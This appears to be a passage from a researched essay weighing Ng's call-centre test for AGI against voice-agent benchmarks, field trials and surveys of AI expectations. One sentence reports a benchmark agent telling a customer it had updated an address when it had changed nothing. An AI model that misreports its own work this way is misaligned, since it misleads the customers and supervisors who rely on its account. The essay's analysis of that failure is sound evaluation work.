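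The scores of around 95% in the table depend heavily on the test, so developers may not have fixed these faults as fully as the scores suggest. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-Realtime-2 95.3%, but The Batch reported in May that the model scored only 47.8 out of 100 on a related test of interruptions and background speech. Thinking Machines Lab, which was promoting a rival model, ran that test and used a higher reasoning setting.

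### The τ-bench tests

τ-bench ("tau-bench") is a family of simulated customer-service tests from Sierra. A language model plays the customer, and the AI agent has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records. At the end, a program compares the company's database with the correct result. If the customer was entitled to exchange one item and the agent exchanged two, it fails, however pleasant the conversation was.

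The first version, in 2024, covered typed conversations with a shop and an airline. According to *DuplexWorld* (2026), that version also introduced a measure called Pass<sup>k</sup>, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task k times in a row. If each attempt were independent, an agent that succeeds 83% of the time would succeed four times in a row only 47% of the time. This measure is closer to what an employer means by reliability than an average score is.

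The second version, τ²-bench, added a telephone company whose customers have to do some of the work, such as changing a setting on their own phone. The agents' success rates were 18 to 25 points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves. Technical support is mostly this kind of guidance. τ³-bench, which Barres, one of its creators, dates to March 2026, added spoken calls, in a test called τ-Voice, and questions that require searching a body of documents.

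τ-Voice uses 278 of the earlier tasks, so its scores show how much ability an agent loses when it has to talk instead of type. Ray and colleagues found that the loss was large. GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks in writing, while the three voice systems solved 31 to 51% with clear American speech and a quiet line. With background noise, a poor connection, varied accents and customers who interrupt, they solved 26 to 38%.

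On average, accents lowered success on the shop tasks the most, by 10 points. The drop was 18 points for xAI's system and 1 point for Google's. These figures are rough because the accents were synthetic, but they suggest that Ng's judge should test machines with callers who have a range of accents, since a machine could match a human operator with some callers and fail with others.

Two people examined 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for 77 of them. Faulty reasoning caused 29 of those 77 failures, and wrong transcription caused 26. In one call, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having changed anything, an error that a supervisor would not have noticed by listening to the call.

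The voice scores have risen quickly since then. Sierra put the best score at 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, when xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 came out. Artificial Analysis gave the same model only 52.1%, according to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, so small differences between scores from different testers mean little. Phonic 1.1 now leads Artificial Analysis' list with 82.8%. That list uses a version of the test called τ-Voice 2.0, but several older models have the same scores on it as in May, so most of the rise is probably real.

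Voice models now do about as well on simulated calls as the best text models did a year ago. However, Ray and colleagues compare voice models with text models, not with human operators, so the scores don't show whether a skilled person would do better or worse than 83%. The simulated customers are also more patient than real ones and never forget anything. Sierra has published the tasks, so developers can tune their models to them, which is Ng's complaint about published test sets.

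Artificial Analysis also has real people talk to the models without knowing which model they are talking to. Its *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* lists booking a dentist's appointment and ordering a takeaway as typical topics. According to its *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, a model succeeds only if it makes the right final booking or order and no unintended ones. The best models complete about 95% of these tasks, but the sample conversations last only two or three minutes.

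The people's preferences don't match the success rates. They like Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best at its lowest reasoning setting, but it completes only 74% of the tasks at that setting. If Ng's judge scored operators by asking callers how the call went, a likeable machine that booked the wrong appointment could outscore a less likeable one that booked the right one.

### AI debt collectors

Human callers most clearly outperformed AI at a Chinese company that lends to online shoppers. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the company's calls to borrowers who had missed a payment. Each month the company randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts owed by borrowers who were late for the second time, and randomly assigned half of these to human callers throughout. AI callers handled the other half from the second to the fifth day, and then people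 took over.

By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than human callers. Once people took over, the gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, but it barely narrowed over the next eleven months. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each later payment.

Call records from the first day show that borrowers didn't hang up on the AI sooner than on human callers, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower. Borrowers who promised the AI they would pay were also less likely to do so.

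Choi and colleagues also made a comparison over a longer period, using more than a million cases on either side of a 300-yuan (about $42) limit. The company leaves debts up to this limit with AI callers almost permanently, and gives slightly larger ones to people by the sixth day. The AI was 9 points behind after a month and 5 after a year.

The AI callers in this study were primitive by today's standards. They used scripts, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and had an obviously synthetic voice. The cases date from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT had much influence on such systems. A current voice model could handle an unusual excuse much better, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how AI would do now.

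But one cause might remain. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine and less embarrassed to break it. If so, an AI caller could do everything a skilled person does and still collect less money. Ng's rule for passing the test doesn't specify whether to judge the quality of the work or its results, and in debt collection the two could lead to different verdicts.

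### AI job interviewers

In the most favourable large experiment, an AI interviewed applicants for customer service jobs. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes the experiment, which was run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring for entry-level jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, a voice agent called Anna AI, or a choice between the two. Anna said at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters reviewed all the interviews and decided whom to hire.

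The firm randomised 67,056 applications, of which 53,660 went directly to a human or AI interviewer, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Applicants in the AI group received an offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% in the human group. Those in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be employed there a month later. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

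More offers don't necessarily mean better interviews, because recruiters might have been more generous to applicants they hadn't interviewed themselves. If so, the extra hires should have turned out worse, but there is no sign that they did. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add in their September revision that the people hired were no less productive.

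The transcripts suggest that Anna did well partly by being consistent. It covered more topics on average, and 42% of its interviews were comprehensive by the researchers' standard, compared with 39% of the human ones. Human recruiters vary in what they remember to ask, which makes their interviews harder to compare. An AI call-centre operator could similarly do well by never skipping a step in the procedure.

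About 5% of applicants ended their AI interviews because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the interviews had technical difficulties. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, which reduced the labour the firm saved. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, but the researchers had registered their plan beforehand, which limits how much such a connection could affect the results.

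Better technology probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments, since Anna used a large language model. The tasks also differ. A job applicant wants something from the interviewer and has good reason to cooperate, while a late borrower often doesn't want the call. An operator in Ng's call centre would get both cooperative and uncooperative callers. Customers who are entitled to a refund will readily give an order number, but those who aren't may hang up when they are refused.

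### Experiments still missing

Nobody seems to have published a trial from 2026 that randomly assigned ordinary customer-service phone calls to a current voice model or a person, though two recent studies come close.

The trial compares the AI sales agent Javo with 59 human associates on 20 websites. Tannenbaum let the associates keep their usual tools, scripts and bonuses, and half of them had at least 25 months' experience, so they are a reasonable standard for "skilled". The associates sell by text chat, though, not by phone. Customers are also told that Javo is an AI, whereas the chat window for a human associate shows a first name. The result helps a website owner choose between the two, but it doesn't separate Javo's ability from customers' feelings about machines.

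In a University of Cologne trial, *Justification for AI Use* (2025), an AI system conducts phone calls from start to finish. But the trial compares two ways for the AI to introduce itself, so it can't show whether a person would have done better.

### AI that helps human operators

Many studies of "AI in customer service" measure how much AI helps human workers, rather than how well it does the job itself. In the best-known one, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced workers improved most, while the best workers became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

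Alibaba's experiment with its staff assistant was larger and properly randomised. Ni and colleagues report that it covered 5,940 workers with less than a year's experience, who handled about 2.56 million chats in four weeks. Customers left only about 390,000 ratings, one for every six or seven chats, so even a trial this large provides little evidence of how most customers felt.

These results can't show that AI would pass Ng's test. Workers could ignore bad suggestions, and the studies don't show what would have happened if the AI had sent every reply itself. An assistant that is wrong one time in five may still save a worker time, but the same error rate would anger many callers if the AI worked alone.

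### What companies have reported

**Klarna**, a Swedish payments company, made the most famous claim. It announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as before, got answers in under two minutes instead of eleven, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept using the assistant, which it said in November 2025 was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

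In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia planned to cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff stay. The bot may have worked as designed, because the bank's admitted mistake was misjudging how many people it needed.

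**Salesforce**, which sells AI agents to other companies, uses them for its own customer support. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He said that AI and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with similar satisfaction scores. In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce executives had lost some trust in language models and were making the company's product rely more on fixed rules.

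There is less evidence for the newer cases. Starlink, the satellite internet service, was using Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 on live customer calls by April 2026, according to Claw Times. An article in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) claims that voice AI agents have a "containment" rate above 97%, as good as top human operators. Containment usually means the call ended without reaching a person. A caller who gives up can count as contained, so the rate doesn't show how many problems the AI solved.

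In nearly all of these cases, the company that measured the results also stood to gain from them. The testing firm Cekura ran an outside check in September, ringing nine companies' live voice agents 30 times each. Its *Voice AI benchmark experiments* (2026) found that almost all of the agents were very reliable on its ten scenarios and differed mainly in how they sounded and how they recovered from interruptions. Cekura sells tests of voice agents, and it didn't ring any human operators for comparison.

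### How routing distorts comparisons

Companies usually send simple requests to AI and difficult ones to people. This is sensible, but it can make the AI look better than the staff even when the staff are better at every kind of call.

Suppose a call centre receives 700 easy calls and 300 hard ones. Human operators would resolve 95% of the easy calls and 60% of the hard ones, while the AI would resolve 90% and 45%. The company gives all the easy calls to the AI and all the hard ones to people.

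| | AI resolves | People resolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy calls | 90% | 95% |
| Hard calls | 45% | 60% |
| The calls each group actually receives | 90% | 60% |
| An equal mix of all calls | 76.5% | 84.5% |

The company can truthfully report that its AI resolves 90% of calls and its staff only 60%. If both took a random mix of calls, the staff would have a resolution rate 8 percentage points higher than the AI's. The company now resolves 810 calls in total, 35 fewer than the 845 its staff would have resolved alone, though it may still save money.

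Comparing the staff's results before and after the AI arrives can mislead in the same way. Their success rate falls from 84.5% to 60% because the remaining calls are harder, even though nobody has become worse at the job. Those calls probably also take longer, so a company that assumes each call handled by the AI saves the staff time of an average call will cut too many jobs.

When a lender upgraded its debt-collection AI, the AI collected 3 points more by the fifth day. The people who took over on the sixth day collected 3 points less, because the borrowers who were easiest to persuade had already paid. Anyone who looked only at the staff's results would have thought the staff had got worse.

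The same problem affects the companies' claims. The similar satisfaction scores Benioff cites for AI and people show that AI matches people only if both handled similar problems, which is unlikely if the AI passed on what it couldn't solve. Klarna's two-minute answers partly reflect which questions the assistant received. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, a simple chatbot at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, sorted the enquiries before the experiment with a more capable AI began, and people got only those the chatbot couldn't resolve. Random assignment solves this problem, so the two experiments with borrowers and job applicants deserve more weight than all the company reports together.

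### How close this comes to Ng's test

The interview experiment comes closest to Ng's test. The AI and the recruiters interviewed similar people by voice, using the same guide, and the firm could measure the results a month later. The AI, Anna, would have passed if Ng's judge had chosen that task and scored it by offers and retention.

But Anna didn't have to learn the job, and none of the studies here tests how an AI operator responds to a supervisor. In the τ-bench tests, the agent reads a policy document much as a new employee reads a manual, but it starts each call afresh.

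The systems also had tools that Ng's operator might not get. τ-Voice lets the agent fetch or change a record with one command, and companies build similar connections for their own AI. If the machine had to use the same screens as the human, it would need to click through them while holding a conversation. The OSWorld 2.0 scores suggest that navigating screens is hard even without a caller.

A current system could plausibly match skilled operators on short, routine calls, such as bookings and simple exchanges. It is less likely to match them over a week of mixed calls, some from angry or uncooperative callers. Voice models have improved so quickly in 2026 that this judgment could soon be out of date. A randomised trial with a few thousand calls would be better evidence than any of the studies above.

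Even a clear pass would not meet Ng's definition of AGI, because one job is too small a sample to show the breadth the definition requires. Call-centre work is a particularly weak choice because many companies already build AI specifically for it. Anna conducted tens of thousands of interviews but did not have to decide whom to hire.

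## Does talk of AGI mislead people?

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng argues for a test on the grounds that loose claims of AGI raise people's expectations, that these expectations distort their choices about study and investment, and that a public failure of the test would lower expectations.

Huang's March claim was certainly loose, but the later steps of the argument have less support. Many Americans worry about AI, and students are leaving computer science, but there is little evidence that talk of AGI is the main reason.

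### What people expect

Pollsters usually ask about "AI" rather than "AGI", so it is hard to check Ng's belief that the public takes AGI to mean AI that can do most or all knowledge work. According to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), chatbots are the technology US adults most often think of first, while 8% think first of robots or science fiction.

Two surveys that asked about something closer to AGI got very different answers. In an undated and evidently old poll by Public First, a British research company, respondents on average expected human-level AGI between 2023 and 2029. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a Swedish survey that asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Most respondents thought this would never happen, and only 12% expected it within ten years. The Swedish question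 covers plumbing and nursing as well as office work, which may explain part of the difference.

The most detailed recent survey, Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compares the company's staff with US adults. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults online in August, and 1,334 Anthropic employees answered mostly the same questions in an internal poll. One set of questions asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional. This is close to Ng's standard, though it applies to single tasks instead of a job.

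| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 39% say yes | 91% say yes |
| How much of your working time could AI cover by 2030? | 28% on average | 75% on average |
| Could AI do at least 80% of your current work by 2030? | 5% say yes | More than half say yes |
| Does a task take a quarter of the time or less with AI? | 26% say yes | 59% say yes |

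The middle two rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last row only those who use AI at work. The survey also left out people who are not online. Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the percentages exclude them.

Even so, few of these workers seem to expect AI to take over most knowledge work soon. Some of them have manual jobs, which lowers the 28% average, but only one in twenty expects AI to be able to do nearly all of their work by 2030. The Anthropic staff expect much more. They use the newest models every day, so their expectations are unlikely to come from headlines, though they have a stake in their company's success.

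People are not especially impressed by what AI can do now either. In an undated YouGov poll, *Artificial Intelligence*, 50% of respondents said AI was worse than professionals at customer service, 22% said it was about equal, and 15% said it was better. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said in March 2026 that AI was developing faster than they had expected. If hype had raised expectations far above reality, we would expect more people to say progress had been slow. However, some respondents may have been judging the pace of progress by the hype itself.

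### Fear for jobs

Many Americans share the worry of the 18-year-old who wrote to Ng. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 58% of respondents, and 69% of those aged 18 to 29, expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs over the next ten years. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also reports growing concern among young adults that AI will take jobs. Job loss was already the most common fear about AI in every US state in late 2025, when Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans.

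People can fear for jobs without believing in AGI, because a narrow system can also replace workers. The Chinese lender, for example, left the collection of its smallest debts to AI callers that only followed scripts. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* that more than 7,300 American adults surveyed in October expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs.

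Using AI doesn't seem to reduce the fear that it will harm jobs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 57% of heavy users expected such harm, as did 58% of people who had not used AI in the past month. If the fear came from an exaggerated idea of what AI can do, regular use might reduce it. The comparison is rough, since heavy users differ from non-users in other ways.

Young people are also less worried about themselves than their general pessimism suggests. When the centre asked in February and March, 29% of those under 30 were worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49.

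One result comes very close to the student's fear of having no meaningful work left. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 64% of US adults agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks. But the alternative was that AI would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. Respondents who expected neither had no suitable answer, so the 64% doesn't show how many adults expect AI to replace people in most tasks.

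### Students and computer science

Ng told the student there would be plenty of work for him for decades and encouraged him to learn to build with AI. In the same letter, published in The Batch (2025), Ng worried that some young people would stay out of AI, or not learn to code, because they believed AGI would leave them no role.

National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrolment in US computer and information science programmes fell this autumn by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, and health majors at four-year colleges grew by 6.2%. The centre doesn't give a cause for the fall in computing.

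The AGI claims of September 2026 can't explain much of this decline, because it began earlier and most students had chosen their courses by then. Older predictions of AGI may have contributed, but there are other explanations. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions the cost of study, limits on federal loans for graduate students, and uncertainty about technology careers because of AI. At graduate level, the decline also extends well beyond computing. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that first-time, full-time enrolment in science, engineering and health programmes fell by about 10% from 2024 to 2025.

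Suppose three students decide against computer science. One has read that AGI is about to arrive. Another has a brother with a computing degree who can't find a junior programming job. The third has watched an AI agent finish her school project in ten minutes. All three count the same in enrolment figures, but only the first is reacting to talk of AGI. If every system failed Ng's test, the first student might change her mind. The other two would have little reason to, because they would learn nothing new about junior programming jobs from the result.

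Comparing subjects would help separate these explanations. A student who expects AGI soon would have reason to avoid accounting and translation as well as programming, since AGI could do all three. If only computing declined, that would suggest students are responding to AI's present ability to write code, or to the job market for programmers. The growth in health courses fits either explanation, because much health work is physical.

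### Executives and investors

Ng's evidence about executives comes from conversations at the World Economic Forum, which he describes in The Batch's *A dispatch from Davos* (2026), written three weeks after he proposed his test. Many chief executives told him that their companies had run lots of small, experimental AI projects without large gains. Ng thinks this happened because the companies added AI to single steps when they should have redesigned whole processes, though it could also be a sign of inflated expectations. If he is right, more accurate beliefs about AGI would not have made those projects succeed.

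The reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank are clearer examples of executives expecting too much. However, both companies misjudged a product they were already using, and neither is known to have acted on a forecast of AGI. Surveys of returns on AI spending can't show whether talk of AGI misleads executives either, because a project can lose money even if the executive had a realistic view of AI. A better survey would ask executives what they expect AI to be able to do by a certain date, then check their answers on that date.

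Hype about AI could inflate spending on data centres while leaving useful products short of money. Ng fears that it will draw too much investment into AI, but in his November letter in The Batch he also describes venture capitalists who are scared to fund start-ups that build applications. They worry that the next model from a leading AI company will wipe these businesses out.

The public already seems sceptical about the spending. In a February 2026 poll, YouGov (2026) found that most Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, and that 58% had little or no trust in it.

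### Are short forecasts wrong?

People are misled only if they expect more than AI will deliver. Ng's view that AGI is decades away is one of several forecasts, each about a different milestone. The table includes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which *When Will AI Transform Society?* cites for comparison. It also includes two 2026 forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June) and the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November). Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

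| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ng | Any intellectual task a human can do | "Decades away or longer" |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Outperform people at all tasks, and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median) |
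| AI Futures Project | Beat top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The institute gave its dates on the assumption that the milestone arrives this century. All these milestones are harder than Ng's test, so a system could pass the test well before reaching any of them.

The different milestones don't explain the wide gap between the last two forecasts, since the AI Futures Project gives the earlier date for what is probably the harder milestone. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before some of this year's fastest progress, while the AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company. Newer evidence deserves some extra weight, but one company's research is a narrow basis for a forecast about virtually all tasks.

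If the student starts a four-year degree in autumn 2026, he will graduate in 2030. On the AI Futures Project's forecast, there is a substantial chance that AI will beat top experts at almost everything before he finishes his second year. His fear would then be reasonable, and Ng's reassurance about decades of work would mislead him. On the institute's forecast, he would be about 40 when AI reached that milestone. He could still struggle to get a first job, because AI could replace beginners in one occupation before it beats the best professionals in every occupation.

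Ng's warning about executives covers only the next year or two. In February 2026, the best agent completed about 4% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. An executive who predicted then that agents would complete a fifth of them by December might have seemed to believe the hype but would have been right, although planning to replace the whole design department would still have been a mistake.

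### How markets reacted to "AGI has arrived"

If claims of AGI were inflating a bubble, investors should respond to them. Huang made his declaration on 6 September, during a holiday weekend, so US markets first reacted two days later. Nvidia's shares fell by 2% that day, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). They had fallen by 0.3% after his claim in March. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15%, and those of SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, rose by 2%. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI gained because its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had put it back in the lead. If he is right, investors were responding to the model rather than to the AGI label.

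A few share prices are weak evidence because they depend on many other things. The economist Basil Halperin prefers real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for every extra point of growth. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of this to spending on data centres. But annual growth of 5 to 10%, which some AI executives talk about, would imply real rates of around 10%, far above today's level.

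Roytburg also describes work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major AI releases. Halperin thinks this suggests that the releases disappointed the market. But yields can also fall when frightened investors buy government bonds for safety. Neither explanation suggests that investors expect each new model to start an enormous boom.

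None of this rules out a bubble. Companies that don't believe in AGI can still build too many data centres based on ordinary sales forecasts. Halperin expects something like "the dot-com boom, but twice as fast and twice as hard", and that boom ended in a crash even though the internet was as important as its supporters had said. If investors paid little attention when Huang announced that AGI had arrived, they might not react much if a judge in the Turing-AGI Test announced that it hadn't.

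### Would a failed test calm people down?

The timing of one survey gives some idea of how quickly public expectations respond to news. Morning Consult happened to repeat Anthropic's questions just after the launch of Astra and the claims by Brockman and Huang, polling 7,613 US adults from 17 to 24 September. The share who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question. OpenAI had also disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof between the two surveys, and news of a mathematical discovery seems a more likely explanation for that rise than the word "AGI".

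Three weeks of dramatic claims and record scores had only a small effect on what people expected for the economy. Sacher and colleagues used Anthropic's economic model to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030 if each person's answers were right. The median was 5.4% in August and 5.6% in September. A failed test would probably get less attention than the launch of Astra, which suggests that its effect would be small too.

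Ng also has reason for caution because public evaluations helped cause some of the funding cuts in past AI winters. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, compared machine translation with human translators and saw no prospect of useful machine translation soon. Government funding for the field then largely ended. In Britain, a critical 1973 report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill had a similar effect. Ng could answer that an earlier evaluation, before expectations had grown so high, would have done less damage. Private companies also provide most of the money now, so one bad report could not cut it off as easily. Still, he can't assume that a round of failures would make investment steadier.

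The AI safety objection is that calming people down could be dangerous. If AI may surpass top experts within two years, governments need to prepare now, and news that every system had failed an AGI test would give them an excuse to wait. The test could also mislead them about the ability that matters most. A system might fail as a call-centre worker because it doesn't retain its supervisor's corrections, but be good enough at AI research to speed up the development of its successors. The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on skill at AI research, which a week of call-centre work wouldn't measure.

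Ng thinks such fears are exaggerated, as his September remark about science fiction shows. According to the newsletter savvymonk, he argues that the leading AI companies have a financial reason to spread stories about AI's power, since a product that sounds unstoppable also sounds valuable. This is a good reason to distrust the companies' statements. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasters who don't sell AI models, and a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a forecast false. Ng also has an interest in the debate, because he teaches people to build with AI and benefits if students keep entering the field.

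Organisers could reduce the danger by repeating the test every few months and giving each result an expiry date. Given how fast scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose this year, a failed test in January could be badly out of date by June.
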